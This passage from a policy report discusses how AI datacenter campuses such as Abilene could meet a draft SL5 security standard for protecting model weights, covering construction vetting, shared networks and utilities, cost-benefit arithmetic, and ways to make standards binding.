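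These aims are compatible if a company builds the slow parts first and leaves the expensive daily routines for later. It could put up shielded walls and vestibules now but run the hall normally. If it then decided it needed SL5, it would disconnect the hall from the outside network and start enforcing escorts and the two-person rule. Six months might be enough for that, provided it had already vetted the staff.

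It wouldn't be enough time for a new building. The first building at Abilene took about 16 months from the start of land clearing to live computing. Chips take even longer, because manufacturers have to include security features before they finalize a design. The draft requires AI chips that can keep the rest of the server out of their memory by themselves, and Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for this. A hall full of today's chips would therefore fail the draft even if the hall itself were built perfectly.

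Construction security may be the hardest part to add later. A company can hire escorts after it decides to adopt SL5, but it can't go back and watch the crew that closed the ceiling two years earlier. The US embassy in Moscow showed how hard it is to prove that a finished building is free of hidden devices. To keep the six-month option open, an AI company would have to vet crews, control drawings and inspect hidden cable runs from the first day of construction, perhaps years before it knew whether it would need SL5.

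Choosing SL5 partway through construction would be especially awkward. In the spring of 2026, half of Abilene's buildings were unfinished. A company that chose SL5 then would have had to either apply the new rules to its live halls while thousands of builders worked nearby or stop construction.

### Could later buildings meet a higher standard?

A phased campus offers a good opportunity to build later buildings to a higher standard than the first. When Crusoe expanded the Abilene project from two buildings to eight, the walls of the last six were planned but not yet built, and the builders had already learned from the first two.

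The last building is the best place for an AI company's most valuable weights. No other halls are going up when it opens, so the weights would avoid most of the overlap with construction. At Abilene, though, Microsoft's expansion next door would weaken that advantage.

A shared network could undo much of the benefit. Crusoe plans to connect all eight buildings on one fabric. The SL5 draft requires any system with a network path to protected information to be in a Red Zone. If a secure eighth building joined the fabric, systems in the first seven would also have to be in Red Zones, and those buildings would need the shielding and vestibules that their builders left out.

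The company could keep the eighth building separate, but then it couldn't use the whole campus for one training run. The draft limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights and requires companies to move larger amounts on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across distant sites infeasible, and two buildings on the same campus could have the same problem if each had its own enclosure. At the limit used in an earlier example, one terabyte takes about three months to leave a building, which is far too slow for chips training a model together.

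One separate building would contain an eighth of Abilene's computing power. That might be enough for storing finished models, running them inside the company or doing sensitive research, but not for the largest training runs. And if the company trained a model in the older buildings, a thief could copy the weights there before they were moved to the secure one.

Someone who shuts down a shared substation or chilled-water system from an older, less secure building can also stop the secure one, even though a pipe or power line doesn't normally carry model weights. The draft's power filtering is meant to stop a different threat, in which someone learns secrets by measuring the electricity supply. If the last building is held to a higher standard, it therefore needs its own cooling controls and power backup, which are easiest to arrange before anyone orders the equipment.

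### How strict should the rules be?

One argument for strict standards is that buildings are expensive to change later. Another is that a shared rule keeps companies from gaining an advantage by skipping security work. Without one, a company that spends three extra months on security may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Threats may also grow during a building's lifetime, so a hall that is secure enough when it opens may not be five years later. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5 and expects AI models to make less capable attackers more dangerous.

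Opponents can reply that strict rules would slow construction to protect halls that don't need it. Suppose SL5 features delayed a 100-megawatt building by three months. At $12 million in revenue per megawatt per year, the delay would cost $300 million, or $2.4 billion for eight buildings. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the features would have to cut the chance of theft by at least 6 percentage points to justify delaying one building, and by at least 48 points to justify delaying all eight. A 48-point cut is implausible unless theft was already very likely.

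The three months and the $5 billion are invented, but the result favors applying the strictest rules to a few halls. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company. If a hostile state could use a stolen model for cyberattacks, the total damage might be far more than $5 billion, and the company would bear only part of it. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in protections that companies can't justify commercially. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies and could profit from such investment. But the argument for public money doesn't depend on trusting them, because it applies whenever others bear most of the damage.

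Rules may not cause delay if developers and bidders know them early enough to plan for them from the start. The American Security Project wants a single federal framework partly to remove barriers to building. Planning ahead works only if the rules stay stable, and nearly all of the current documents are early drafts.

RAND describes several ways governments or companies could make standards binding: a government-enforced regime for high-risk developers, a federal program that authorizes developers to supply the government, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer government support. Inspectors would need access to the site during construction, because after handover they could test the doors and cameras but would have to rely on the builder's account of what is inside the walls.
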